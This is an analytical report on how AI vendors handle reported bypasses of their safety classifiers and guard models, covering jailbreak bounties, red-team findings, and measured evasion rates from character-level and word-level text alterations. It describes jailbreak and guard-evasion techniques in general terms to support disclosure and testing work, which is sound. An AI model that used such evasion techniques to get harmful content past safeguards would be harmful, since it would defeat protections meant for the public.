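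Whether a bypass qualifies could also depend on the model's age. Microsoft's Copilot bounty requires researchers to reproduce the flaw on the latest, fully patched version, which is sensible for a product that the vendor updates for everyone. If Meta applied a similar rule to Prompt Guard, a new bypass of the 2024 model would not qualify, even if many people still download it.

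## Bounty programmes that pay for classifier bypasses

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outside researchers to bypass the classifiers that guard their language models. These classifiers mainly block help with biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Most vendors that mention jailbreaks in their disclosure policies exclude them, but in these programmes the company asks for them. It chooses the model, the questions and usually the participants, and says in advance what it will pay for.

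### Anthropic's first two contests

In August 2024, Anthropic announced an invite-only programme with HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and counted an attempt as a success only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all ten in detail. It estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months. According to VentureBeat, none of them succeeded.

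The second contest, in February 2025, was public and had eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak the organisers called borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

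The classifiers therefore looked much stronger in the first contest than in the second. The second, public contest had almost twice as many participants, and passing one level at a time may have helped them see which ideas were working. The two contests may also have tested different versions of the classifiers. The first contest's few months without a winner were weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

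Later in 2025, Anthropic opened another invite-only round to test an updated version of the classifiers, this time paying up to $25,000. It is unclear which improvements, if any, came from the winning entries.

### Why the main prize requires a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI's version of the rule is stricter because it requires a single prompt that, starting from a new chat, gets answers to every question on a fixed list.

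The rule partly reflects how the companies expect harm to happen. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps, so a bypass that works for one question would help them much less than one that works for all of them. Anthropic similarly says that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a cyberattack.

The rule also makes a report much easier to check. The vendor's staff can run the submitted prompt and see whether it gets detailed answers to all ten questions, whereas a vendor can argue indefinitely with a general complaint that its classifier can be fooled. The rule also addresses several of the reasons that vendors give for excluding jailbreaks. Researchers don't have to demonstrate impact, because the company has already decided that the answers would be dangerous, and a method that works on ten questions is unlikely to be a fluke.

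Grading still requires some judgement, because a model can give a confident answer that is useless in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says that the company grades answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric, pays on a sliding scale, and decides at its sole discretion. A participant who disagrees with the grade therefore has little basis for an appeal.

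The rule also sets a high bar, so participants may have extracted quite a lot of forbidden material even if none of them found a universal jailbreak. A method with an independent 80% chance of getting a good answer to each question would succeed on all ten only about 11% of the time, and on all five questions of a shorter list about 33% of the time. Real questions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

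Makers of standalone guards could use the same approach with prompts that aren't about biology. Meta, for example, could publish a fixed set of malicious prompts and promise to treat as a flaw any single way of altering text that gets most of them past Prompt Guard. Researchers would then know what to send, and Meta could rerun the same test on the next version.

### The later biology programmes

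Anthropic's programme is now ongoing, and under its March 2026 terms researchers can apply at any time. Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, though participants have no way of seeing whether it does.

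OpenAI (2025) began its first biology bounty in July 2025. It invited a vetted list of specialists and considered other applicants. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. In the next round, for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. This tested the classifiers more clearly, since a jailbreak now had to avoid detection as well as get the model to answer.

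In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions. The top reward stayed at $25,000, and the terms no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that the contest covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop application. The shorter list may have made the contest easier to win, unless the five questions were harder.

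On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. From late July, only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part in the GPT-5.5 round, whether anyone had won, or what it had changed as a result. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted more effort, or because somebody had won and it wanted more reports of that kind.

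Researchers outside the private programme have fewer options. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks in which hostile text takes over an agent, if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI invites interested researchers to apply for the private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

### Amazon's report and the cyber programme

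Anthropic opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after a bypass report led to the suspension of a newly released model. The model, Claude Fable 5, had strong hacking skills and was released on June 9 with strict classifiers to limit misuse. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

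According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

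This is an unusually well-documented case of a vendor retraining a guard in response to a specific report. Anthropic said who had reported the bypass, what it changed, how well the change worked and what drawbacks it had for users. It did so within 18 days of the directive, but few vendors would have such a strong reason to hurry.

Accounts of Anthropic's first reaction differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says it moved quickly. Both could be right, since CNAS is describing the days before the directive and Anthropic is mostly describing the weeks after it. CNAS also quotes Anthropic as saying it had received only "verbal evidence". If so, the company may not have had enough information to reproduce the bypass.

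Anthropic still considers the bypass minor. All the other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it says that Amazon's technique got only requests of that kind through. Anthropic has since relaxed these limits, and it says that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false alarms, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Some of what Amazon's researchers obtained through a bypass in June may therefore no longer require one.

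The new HackerOne programme came with a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others can obtain the technique. The total sets a minimum rating that staff can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Under that rule, Amazon's report would probably have been rated informational, even though it led to a model being taken offline worldwide and to a new classifier.

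El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, welcomes Anthropic's severity scale because many papers measure jailbreaks only against collections of blocked prompts. The scale should help readers tell an impressive percentage from a dangerous result. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily others can obtain it, while a published one scores the maximum. That is a sensible way to measure risk, but it could discourage private reporting if Anthropic tied payments to the scale, because it would pay less for confidential techniques. Anthropic's announcements of the programme give no reward figures.

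### What participants may not say

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal the questions, the details of the classifiers, the models they tested, who else took part, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's confidentiality terms for its 2025 rounds and for GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, so a winner could not publicly describe how OpenAI had replied.

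Some of this secrecy is justified. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak once it is published, and the answers in these contests could help someone make a weapon. A company needs time to train a new classifier and check that it does not block too much harmless text. Publishing the questions would also show outsiders what the company considers most dangerous and spoil the test for later rounds.

These reasons are weaker once the company has fixed the jailbreak. Some danger remains, because a variant might still work or another company's model might have the same weakness. But the second possibility, which Hackett and colleagues' results make more plausible, is also a reason to tell that company. Under these agreements, a researcher who suspects that a winning method works elsewhere needs Anthropic's permission to warn anyone.

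For flaws it finds in other people's software, by contrast, Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because it expects other people's models to find the same bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Attackers could rediscover a jailbreak too. One difference is that people who run vulnerable software can patch it or switch it off, while a Claude user can do nothing about Anthropic's classifiers. That is a fair reason to keep the prompts secret, but it hardly explains why a jailbreak should stay secret indefinitely after it is fixed.

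Both companies could publish more without helping attackers. Customers would learn a good deal about how each company responds from the number of valid reports in each round, how long each fix took, and the results of a later retest. Anthropic released participant numbers and results for its first two contests, apparently without harm.

### Reports from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports safeguard failures to their developers without competing for a prize. In September 2025, the institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing and voluntary. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the team shares its results and that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Most independent researchers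 get less of a response, though his description does not show how often the fixes work.

In December 2025 the institute reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours.

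The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that within a few hours it had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that after about two days it had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks carried out by an agent. Anthropic included the finding in the model's safety documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Because the test covered the launch version, Anthropic seems to have released safeguards that it already knew a skilled team could get past. It may have strengthened them later, and other layers such as monitoring might have caught a real attacker. Still, Anthropic disclosed the bypass without fixing it first, which is defensible if no fix would be complete.

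These results also show that the number of hours spent on a bounty is a poor measure of security. Anthropic said at launch that an external bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The institute made serious progress in about two days, although it may not have reached a universal jailbreak either. A small expert team with better methods can achieve more than hundreds of hours of ordinary attempts, so a vendor that cites only its bounty hours may reassure customers too much.

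Public institutes don't always publish their results in a form that customers can use. In one demonstration for the New York Times, a model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the model's name. CNAS wants the US government to run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it against models from across the industry and decide when to publish. This could address the main drawback of private bounties, because other vendors would learn of methods that affected them. It would also give the government a lot of control over what researchers may say.

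### Reports that nobody invited

In a bounty programme, the vendor has staff waiting for reports, money set aside and a test that both sides agreed on beforehand. A good response there shows that the vendor can assess a bypass and perhaps fix it. It is much weaker evidence of how the vendor handles an unsolicited email from a stranger, who may have tested a different model, used different questions and already posted the result online.

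Anthropic examined one such claim in June 2026, when a researcher said publicly that he had jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public. The first point is plausible because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, whose answers a user could mistake for Fable 5's. A fixed set of questions would have made the dispute much easier to settle. Anthropic was also judging a claim against its own product while jailbreaks of that product were in the news, so the case is weak evidence of how it treats reports that get less publicity.

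Some jailbreaks may never reach the vendor's programme. 0DIN is a bounty business that pays researchers for jailbreaks of many companies' models. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN claimed that it had already held eleven jailbreaks when one made headlines. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and it is unclear how many of the eleven Anthropic knew about. Researchers who sell to such a business can avoid the vendor's application process and its choice of questions, but the vendor's count of reports will then be too low.

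## Tests of whether fixes and new versions held

Researchers who bypass a guard model rarely retest it after its maker changes it. The most detailed public measurements come from Mindgard's 2025 study with Lancaster University. The study was designed to find weaknesses rather than check fixes, but it offers some evidence on fixes because it covered two versions of one startup's guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which Microsoft had promised to improve after Mindgard's report.

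### What Hackett and colleagues measured

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett and colleagues tested six guards on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, first as written and then with character-level or word-level alterations. The guards were Prompt Shields, Meta's first Prompt Guard, two versions of Protect AI's classifier, and the classifiers from Vijil and NVIDIA. They counted an alteration as successful if the guard labelled the altered prompt harmless.

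These are the average results on prompt injections for four of the guards, from the April 2025 version of the paper:

| Guard | Missed before alteration | Passed after character-level changes | Passed after word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 2.76% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 95.18% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | 67.87% |

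The attack success rates appear to be shares of all altered prompts, not only of those the guard had caught before they were altered. The best word-level result against Prompt Shields was 73.11%, or 348 of the 476 injections. At its normal detection rate, Prompt Shields would have caught only about 280 of the 476 unaltered, so roughly 70 of the 348 were probably prompts it would have missed anyway.

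Attacks can therefore succeed at similar rates against two guards even when altering the text helps the attacker much more against one of them. Out of 1,000 injections, Prompt Shields would miss about 411 unaltered and 720 after an average character-level change, a difference of about 309. Prompt Guard would miss one or two unaltered and 704 altered, a difference of about 700. Even a perfect fix for character-level changes would leave Prompt Shields missing the roughly 411 that got through unaltered.

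Prompt Guard's 0.15% baseline cannot come from the 476 injections, because a single miss among 476 would be 0.21%. All the injection baselines fit a set of 650 prompts, so Hackett and colleagues probably measured them on a larger set than the 476. The subtraction above is therefore approximate, but the gap between 309 and 700 is too wide for this to matter much.

Prompt Guard's near-perfect baseline is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the baselines cover only malicious prompts. A guard that flagged every text would score 100%. In Meta's later benchmark, the same model caught 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, which suggests that its high baseline score came partly from a tendency to flag text whether or not it was malicious.

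It is also uncertain how many of the altered prompts would have worked on an LLM. Hackett and colleagues did some checks but write that the effect of the alterations on the original attack needs more rigorous measurement. Some prompts counted as successes because they got past the guard may have had no effect on an LLM.

Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts* concludes that no guardrail is best, and its table supports this. Prompt Guard resisted word-level changes almost completely but did badly against character-level ones, while version 2 of Protect AI's guard did roughly the opposite. A customer who ran both would probably stop more attacks than with either alone, but an attacker could combine the two kinds of change, and the customer would get both guards' false alarms.

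The study also measured how much an open-weight guard helps someone attacking a hosted one. Using Protect AI's version 2 to choose which words to change improved seven of the eight word-level methods against Prompt Shields on injections, but only modestly. The best result rose from 69.96% to 73.11%. On jailbreaks, the best result rose from 12 of 78 to 15 of 78, but Prompt Shields missed eight of the 78 even when they were unaltered.

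### Protect AI's two versions

Version 2 of Protect AI's guard did better than version 1 on every injection measure in the table. The share of injections passing after character-level changes fell from 77.32% to 20.26%, and the share passing after word-level changes fell from 95.18% to 67.87%. The study has no jailbreak results for version 2.

Two of the character-level methods always got past version 2, so for the average to be only 20.26%, the others must have succeeded less than 5% of the time on average. The guard missed 15.85% of unaltered injections, so most character-level methods made injections easier to catch. Perhaps Protect AI's training had taught version 2 to treat strangely written text as suspicious in itself. If so, it may also flag harmless messages with odd spelling or unusual symbols, but the study did not test harmless text.

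Word-level changes still raised the share of injections that got past version 2 by about 52 percentage points, compared with about 33 for version 1. The increase was smaller for version 1 because it already missed so many unaltered injections. Even so, version 2 was the better guard, since fewer altered prompts got past it overall.

Mindgard's report could not have caused the improvement, because Protect AI released version 2 in April 2024 and Mindgard did not report the bypass to the company until March 12, 2025. Somebody else may have reported a similar weakness earlier, or Protect AI may have learned of one from published research. The simplest explanation is that the company trained a better model in the ordinary course of its work.

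This also makes other vendors' new versions harder to interpret. If guards improve a lot without any report, a better version that follows a report might have appeared anyway. The evidence that a report prompted a change is stronger when the change matches the reported weakness, as with the new tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2. For Protect AI, the useful comparison would be between version 2 and a model trained after March 2025, but nobody appears to have published one.

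### Whether the Azure tests followed Microsoft's fix

Mindgard reported the Prompt Shields bypass in June 2024 and says Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by October. Hackett and colleagues published their results in April 2025. Their high success rates would suggest that the mitigations were weak if they ran the tests in 2025, but tests from the summer of 2024 would not show how well the mitigations worked.

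The paper gives no date for the Azure runs, and the other evidence does not settle when they took place. Hackett and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, while Mindgard's earlier Azure tests had used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tried more than twice as many character-level methods as in the earlier tests. So at least part of the work was new and came after the June report. But Mindgard wrote in its account of the Azure bypasses that it planned to publish a more detailed paper in December 2024, which suggests much of the testing was already complete or under way. Mindgard also says its conference poster on the Azure guards was based on research from 2024.

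Microsoft was changing Prompt Shields during those months. In *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*, Shao (2024) announced its move from preview to general release on September 3. The tests could therefore have involved the preview, the first general release or the version with the October mitigations.

Microsoft's classifier detected 89.03% of unaltered jailbreaks in Mindgard's earlier tests and 89.74% in those reported in the paper. The similar rates are weak evidence about whether Microsoft made a change between the tests, because one would expect them if Microsoft had not changed the classifier or if it had changed only how the service handles altered text.

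In its summary of the paper, Mindgard says vendors were "already working on fixes" and that Microsoft and NVIDIA had acknowledged the issues. Mindgard therefore seems not to have considered the October mitigations final. But it did not claim to have retested them, and it would be unfair to Microsoft to treat the 71.98% as the failure rate of its fix. Mindgard could probably settle whether the figure applies to the fix by publishing the date of each run.

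### Later tests and adaptive attacks

Outsiders have tested several newer guards since then, but mostly with new attacks, so the results do not show whether the reported bypass still works. Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception, because the spacing trick from 2024 should fail against it, based on Chester's reading of its tokenizer. But nobody appears to have published results from running Mindgard's altered prompts on it. That test would be easy to run, because anyone can download the guard, and Mindgard has put the original and altered prompts side by side on Hugging Face.

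Vendors' own results are hard to use as retests. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its retrained classifier, for example, covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Microsoft says that Prompt Shields now produces fewer false positives because it can take a prompt's context into account. That doesn't show whether Prompt Shields still misses altered text, since a guard can also reduce false positives by flagging less of everything.

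Studies of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the guard's earlier responses, are more discouraging. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero.

Attackers' success against Prompt Guard depends heavily on how much of the prompt they can change. Hackett and colleagues' word-level methods used the guard's scores to decide which words to change, but had to keep the prompt mostly intact, and they succeeded 2.76% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that could rewrite the whole prompt, and it got past a Prompt Guard model around nine times in ten. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the guard, so the comparison is rough. Still, a customer who saw only the 2.76% figure would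 have badly overestimated how well the guard resists attack.

Retraining does not seem to solve this problem, since an attacker who could repeatedly query Kanwat's retrained guard still bypassed it on nearly every test item. Fixing a reported method protects a vendor's customers from people who copy that method, which is worth doing because most attackers probably copy known methods. It does much less to stop someone with the time and skill to search for a new one.

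### The claim that no set of guardrails can be complete

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a mathematical case for this pessimism. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. NIST promoted it in June, claiming that for any AI system, some prompt can defeat the guardrails, and attackers only need to find it.

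The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about arithmetic. Vassilev begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

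1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Pick a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
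3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
4. The search program would be short. It has a fixed length plus the space needed to store *n*, which is about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. So a program shorter than *n* bits would output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, and the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is often true.

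Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. The checker cannot establish how long a program has to be to output a given prompt, but a guard can block the prompt without knowing this. For example, a guard that blocked every text would stop every forbidden prompt and still be unable to prove the statement in step 2. The search in step 3 also needs some way to identify the forbidden prompts, which is most of what a guard is supposed to do.

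Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite but, as he points out, far too large for anyone to test them all. Someone could still label every prompt in principle, so the obstacle is practical rather than logical. Part of his proof for this case is also wrong. If short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, the statement in step 2 is false, and a properly working checker would not confirm it.

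Vassilev's conclusion may well be true in practice, and earlier in the paper he gives a better argument for it than the one from Gödel. He argues that guardrails depend on interpreting language, and because language is ambiguous, attackers can hide a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways. He also cites Zou and colleagues' large public competition of 2025, in which attacks on LLM agents succeeded almost every time. Together with the adaptive studies, this is good evidence that current guards can't stop every attacker.

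*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is more helpful for thinking about fixes, though it concerns the programs an AI agent tries to run, not the prompts people send it. For any non-trivial set of dangerous programs of the kind the paper defines, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and nothing else. Such an algorithm would decide exactly which programs are dangerous, which the paper shows is impossible. A finite blacklist fails too, because the set of dangerous programs is infinite. But the result doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some safe ones. Similarly, makers of guard models can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

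A vendor could cite either paper to explain why it has not promised a complete fix, but neither paper is a good reason to leave a known bypass open. Even if some bypass will always exist, a vendor may still be able to close a particular one, as Meta appears to have done with the spacing trick. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find prompts that work, and he thinks that updating a policy with newly discovered ones may be effective. According to NIST, he recommends constant searching by internal attack teams, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Leaving a published bypass open works against that aim because attackers can find it with almost no effort.

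A vendor can have a good reason to leave a bypass open if a particular fix would block too much harmless text, but it should be able to support that claim with measurements.

### What a sound retest needs

A retest should start by running the prompts from the original report, both unaltered and altered, on the old guard and the new one. For each guard, testers should count the prompts it caught before alteration but missed afterwards. This count leaves out prompts the guard would have missed anyway, which avoids the confusion over baselines in the 2025 study.

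Passing that test is necessary but proves little. Once a researcher has published the altered prompts or sent them to the vendor, the vendor can add them to the training data, and the new model may have learned only those examples. Testers should also try variants the vendor has not seen, first by applying the reported method to fresh prompts and then by using related methods. A guard that catches all the original inputs but only half of the fresh ones has a partial fix at best. Researchers could make this easier by keeping some of their altered prompts private when they report a bypass, then testing with them once the vendor says the fix is finished.

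The retest should also include an adaptive attack, with the same limit on attempts against both versions of the guard. Without a limit, an attacker may eventually beat both, and any progress would not show in the results. If the old guard is bypassed after ten attempts on average and the new one after a thousand, the vendor has made attacks take much more effort, which is the kind of progress Vassilev recommends.

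Testers also need to measure false alarms on harmless text. If a company receives 10,000 harmless messages a day and a new guard raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%, the guard would block 300 more harmless messages every day, and the company might well switch it off. The harmless texts should include messages that resemble altered attacks, such as ones with typing errors, accented names, emoji or a mixture of languages. Without them, testers would not notice that a guard had learned to flag all unusual writing, because it would do very well on the altered attacks.

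Tests should compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate. A vendor can make almost any guard catch more attacks by lowering the score at which it flags text, but customers who control that threshold could have done the same with the old version. If the new guard catches more altered prompts while flagging no more harmless text, the vendor has improved the model itself.

Testers should also send the altered prompts that get past the guard to an LLM and record how many still work, since only those are bypasses. They should use enough prompts to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a guard catches all of 78 altered jailbreaks, its true miss rate could still be nearly 4%, compared with about 0.6% if it catches all of 476. Different prompts are better than many variants of one, because a guard that catches one variant will probably catch others like it.

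Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight guard at any time. An update to a hosted guard normally removes the old version, so to check a fix later, a researcher has to save the full results of the first test, including the date, the region, the settings and the guard's response to every prompt. Google's numbered filter versions make Model Armor easier to test than most hosted guards. Customers can run the same prompts through versions 1, 2 and 3, but in most regions only until December 17, 2026, when Google retires the first two. No such comparison appears to be public.

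It is less clear who would pay for regular retests. According to SecurityBrief, Mindgard argues that buyers lack independent evidence on whether guardrails work, and that guardrails need frequent re-evaluation. Mindgard has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such evaluations, but the public record on fixes supports it. A vendor could do most of the retesting itself at little extra cost, since it presumably tests new models before release. Its results would be much more convincing if the researcher who reported the bypass supplied the unseen variants and was free to publish the outcome.

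## Comparison with disclosure in conventional software

Guard model vendors have often responded to bypass reports slowly or with no public record of a response, but makers of conventional software sometimes do the same. A fair comparison would require the same people to send similar reports to both kinds of vendor. Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge came close to doing so in 2021, when they reported related flaws to suppliers of language-processing systems and to makers of programming tools.

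### Bad Characters and Trojan Source

The flaws described in Bad Characters and Trojan Source both come from the way computers store text. Some characters are invisible, some look identical to others, and some change the order in which text appears on screen, so a person and a program can read the same line differently. Bad Characters used this to mislead machine translation, toxic content filters (which do much the same job as guard models) and other language systems. Trojan Source used it to write code that looks harmless to a human reviewer but does something else when it runs.

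Cambridge security researchers told four suppliers of large language systems about the first flaw and nineteen suppliers of software tools about the second, according to their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson) reports that all nineteen confirmed receipt and nine eventually committed to a patch. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk on the two cases in 2022, though they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

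In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) writes that by the end of 2023 the language suppliers had made "virtually no changes" in more than two years. His one exception is Google Translate, which had apparently become resistant to look-alike and invisible characters but not to those that reorder text. He does not mention a fix from Microsoft.

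Forty-seven percent of the tool suppliers promised a fix, compared with 25% of the language suppliers. That gap is weak evidence by itself because there were only four language suppliers. If ten of the 23 suppliers acted and the kind of product made no difference, one or none of the ten would be a language supplier about 40% of the time. If Microsoft had finished its fix, the language suppliers would have been slightly ahead, at two out of four.

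The speed of the fixes is better evidence of a difference. The researchers gave the tool suppliers 99 days, and several had patches ready when the embargo ended on November 1, 2021. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, began showing a warning on affected files. The team behind the programming language Rust released a compiler that warned about the reordering characters. Some of these fixes were also partial. GitHub's, for example, did not cover invisible or look-alike characters. But programmers could see what had changed, and several suppliers published advisories, whereas Boucher had to infer Google's change from how Translate behaved.

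Nine out of nineteen is also a poor result by the standards of conventional software, where vendors have met Project Zero's deadline for nearly all of its reports. One likely reason is that Project Zero mostly reports familiar kinds of bug in a single product, whereas several different products could have blocked Trojan Source. Boucher points out that the makers of languages and code editors could blame each other. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the report was "not about a bug in Java as such" and closed it. The Go and C# teams made no commitments.

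Vendors can make the same argument about guard models. The maker of a guard can say that the LLM should have refused the request, the maker of the LLM can say that a filter should have caught it, and both can blame the customer's settings. The Java case shows that a vendor can make this argument without a classifier, so at least some of the weak response to guard bypasses probably has little to do with machine learning.

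Several suppliers used outside companies to screen the researchers' reports. These companies often replied within hours, but they closed many reports as no threat because the flaw did not match a well-known pattern. The researchers usually got such reports accepted by asking for one of the supplier's own employees to review them. Five suppliers paid a total of $11,232, though two of them had at first refused to pay anything.

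A vendor's decision to close a report about a guard may therefore be a screening error that the researcher could challenge. This seems less likely for Trendyol's report on LlamaFirewall, which Meta reviewed for about a month before closing, but it could well be true of reports closed within a day or two.

### Differences in how the researchers reported the flaws

The researchers pressed suppliers much harder over Trojan Source than over Bad Characters. For Trojan Source, they sent suppliers a two-page summary with possible fixes, set a deadline, brought in the coordination centre CERT/CC, obtained two CVE numbers, built a website and gave journalists an advance copy of the paper. The site had 42,453 views in its first 48 hours. For Bad Characters, they only wrote to people they knew at the companies, because they did not expect bug bounty programmes to accept flaws in machine-learning systems.

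This could explain much of the gap. A message to an acquaintance at a company may never enter its flaw-tracking system, and then nobody has to close it or explain why it is still open. Boucher noticed that suppliers paid more attention once he added CVE numbers to existing conversations. The language suppliers might have responded better if their reports had also carried CVE numbers.

Boucher also suggests reasons that concern the suppliers. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than operating system developers are, and customers may expect less reliability from language systems. The press also paid much less attention to Bad Characters. A company's security and machine-learning teams could each expect the other to deal with the problem.

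Confusion over whose job it was to fix the problem seems a better explanation than the cost of retraining, though cost is the most obvious of these reasons. One of the defences the researchers proposed was to clean up the text before the model reads it, which a supplier can do in ordinary code without changing the model. This needs some care, because Arabic and Hebrew text can contain the reordering characters for good reasons, but it costs much less than retraining. If cost had been the main obstacle, more of the suppliers would probably have chosen this defence.

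Today's guard vendors have fewer excuses than the language suppliers had in 2021. They sell or publish their models as security tools, so they can't easily claim that security is another team's problem, and journalists now cover bypasses eagerly. The comparison with 2021 may therefore overstate the current gap. Still, in 2025 Trendyol used invisible characters to get text past Meta's guardrail, about four years after the Cambridge team described the problem and a simple defence.

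### Time from report to publication

Guard model bypasses usually become public much sooner than the 90 days that vendors of ordinary software expect. The table shows the time from private report to first publication for the cases with usable dates, and for Trojan Source as a comparison.

| Reporter and product | Reported | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Prompt Guard | July 2024 | July 29, 2024 | 6 at most |
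| Mindgard, Azure text filter | March 4, 2024 | June 18, 2024 | 106 |
| Mindgard, Prompt Shields | June 6, 2024 | June 24, 2024 | 18 |
| Mindgard, Prompt Guard | March 11, 2025 | March 13, 2025 | 2 |
| Mindgard, Protect AI's classifiers | March 12, 2025 | March 31, 2025 | 19 |
| Mindgard, Vijil's classifier | March 14, 2025 | March 28, 2025 | 14 |
| Trendyol, LlamaFirewall | May 5, 2025 | By July 13, 2025 | 69 at most |
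| Aim Labs, Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 131 to 161 |
| Boucher and Anderson, programming tools | July 25, 2021 | November 1, 2021 | 99 |

Six of the eight guard model reports became public in under 90 days, and five of those in under three weeks. Microsoft was involved in both of the longer embargoes, but also in the 18-day one, so its involvement doesn't explain the difference.

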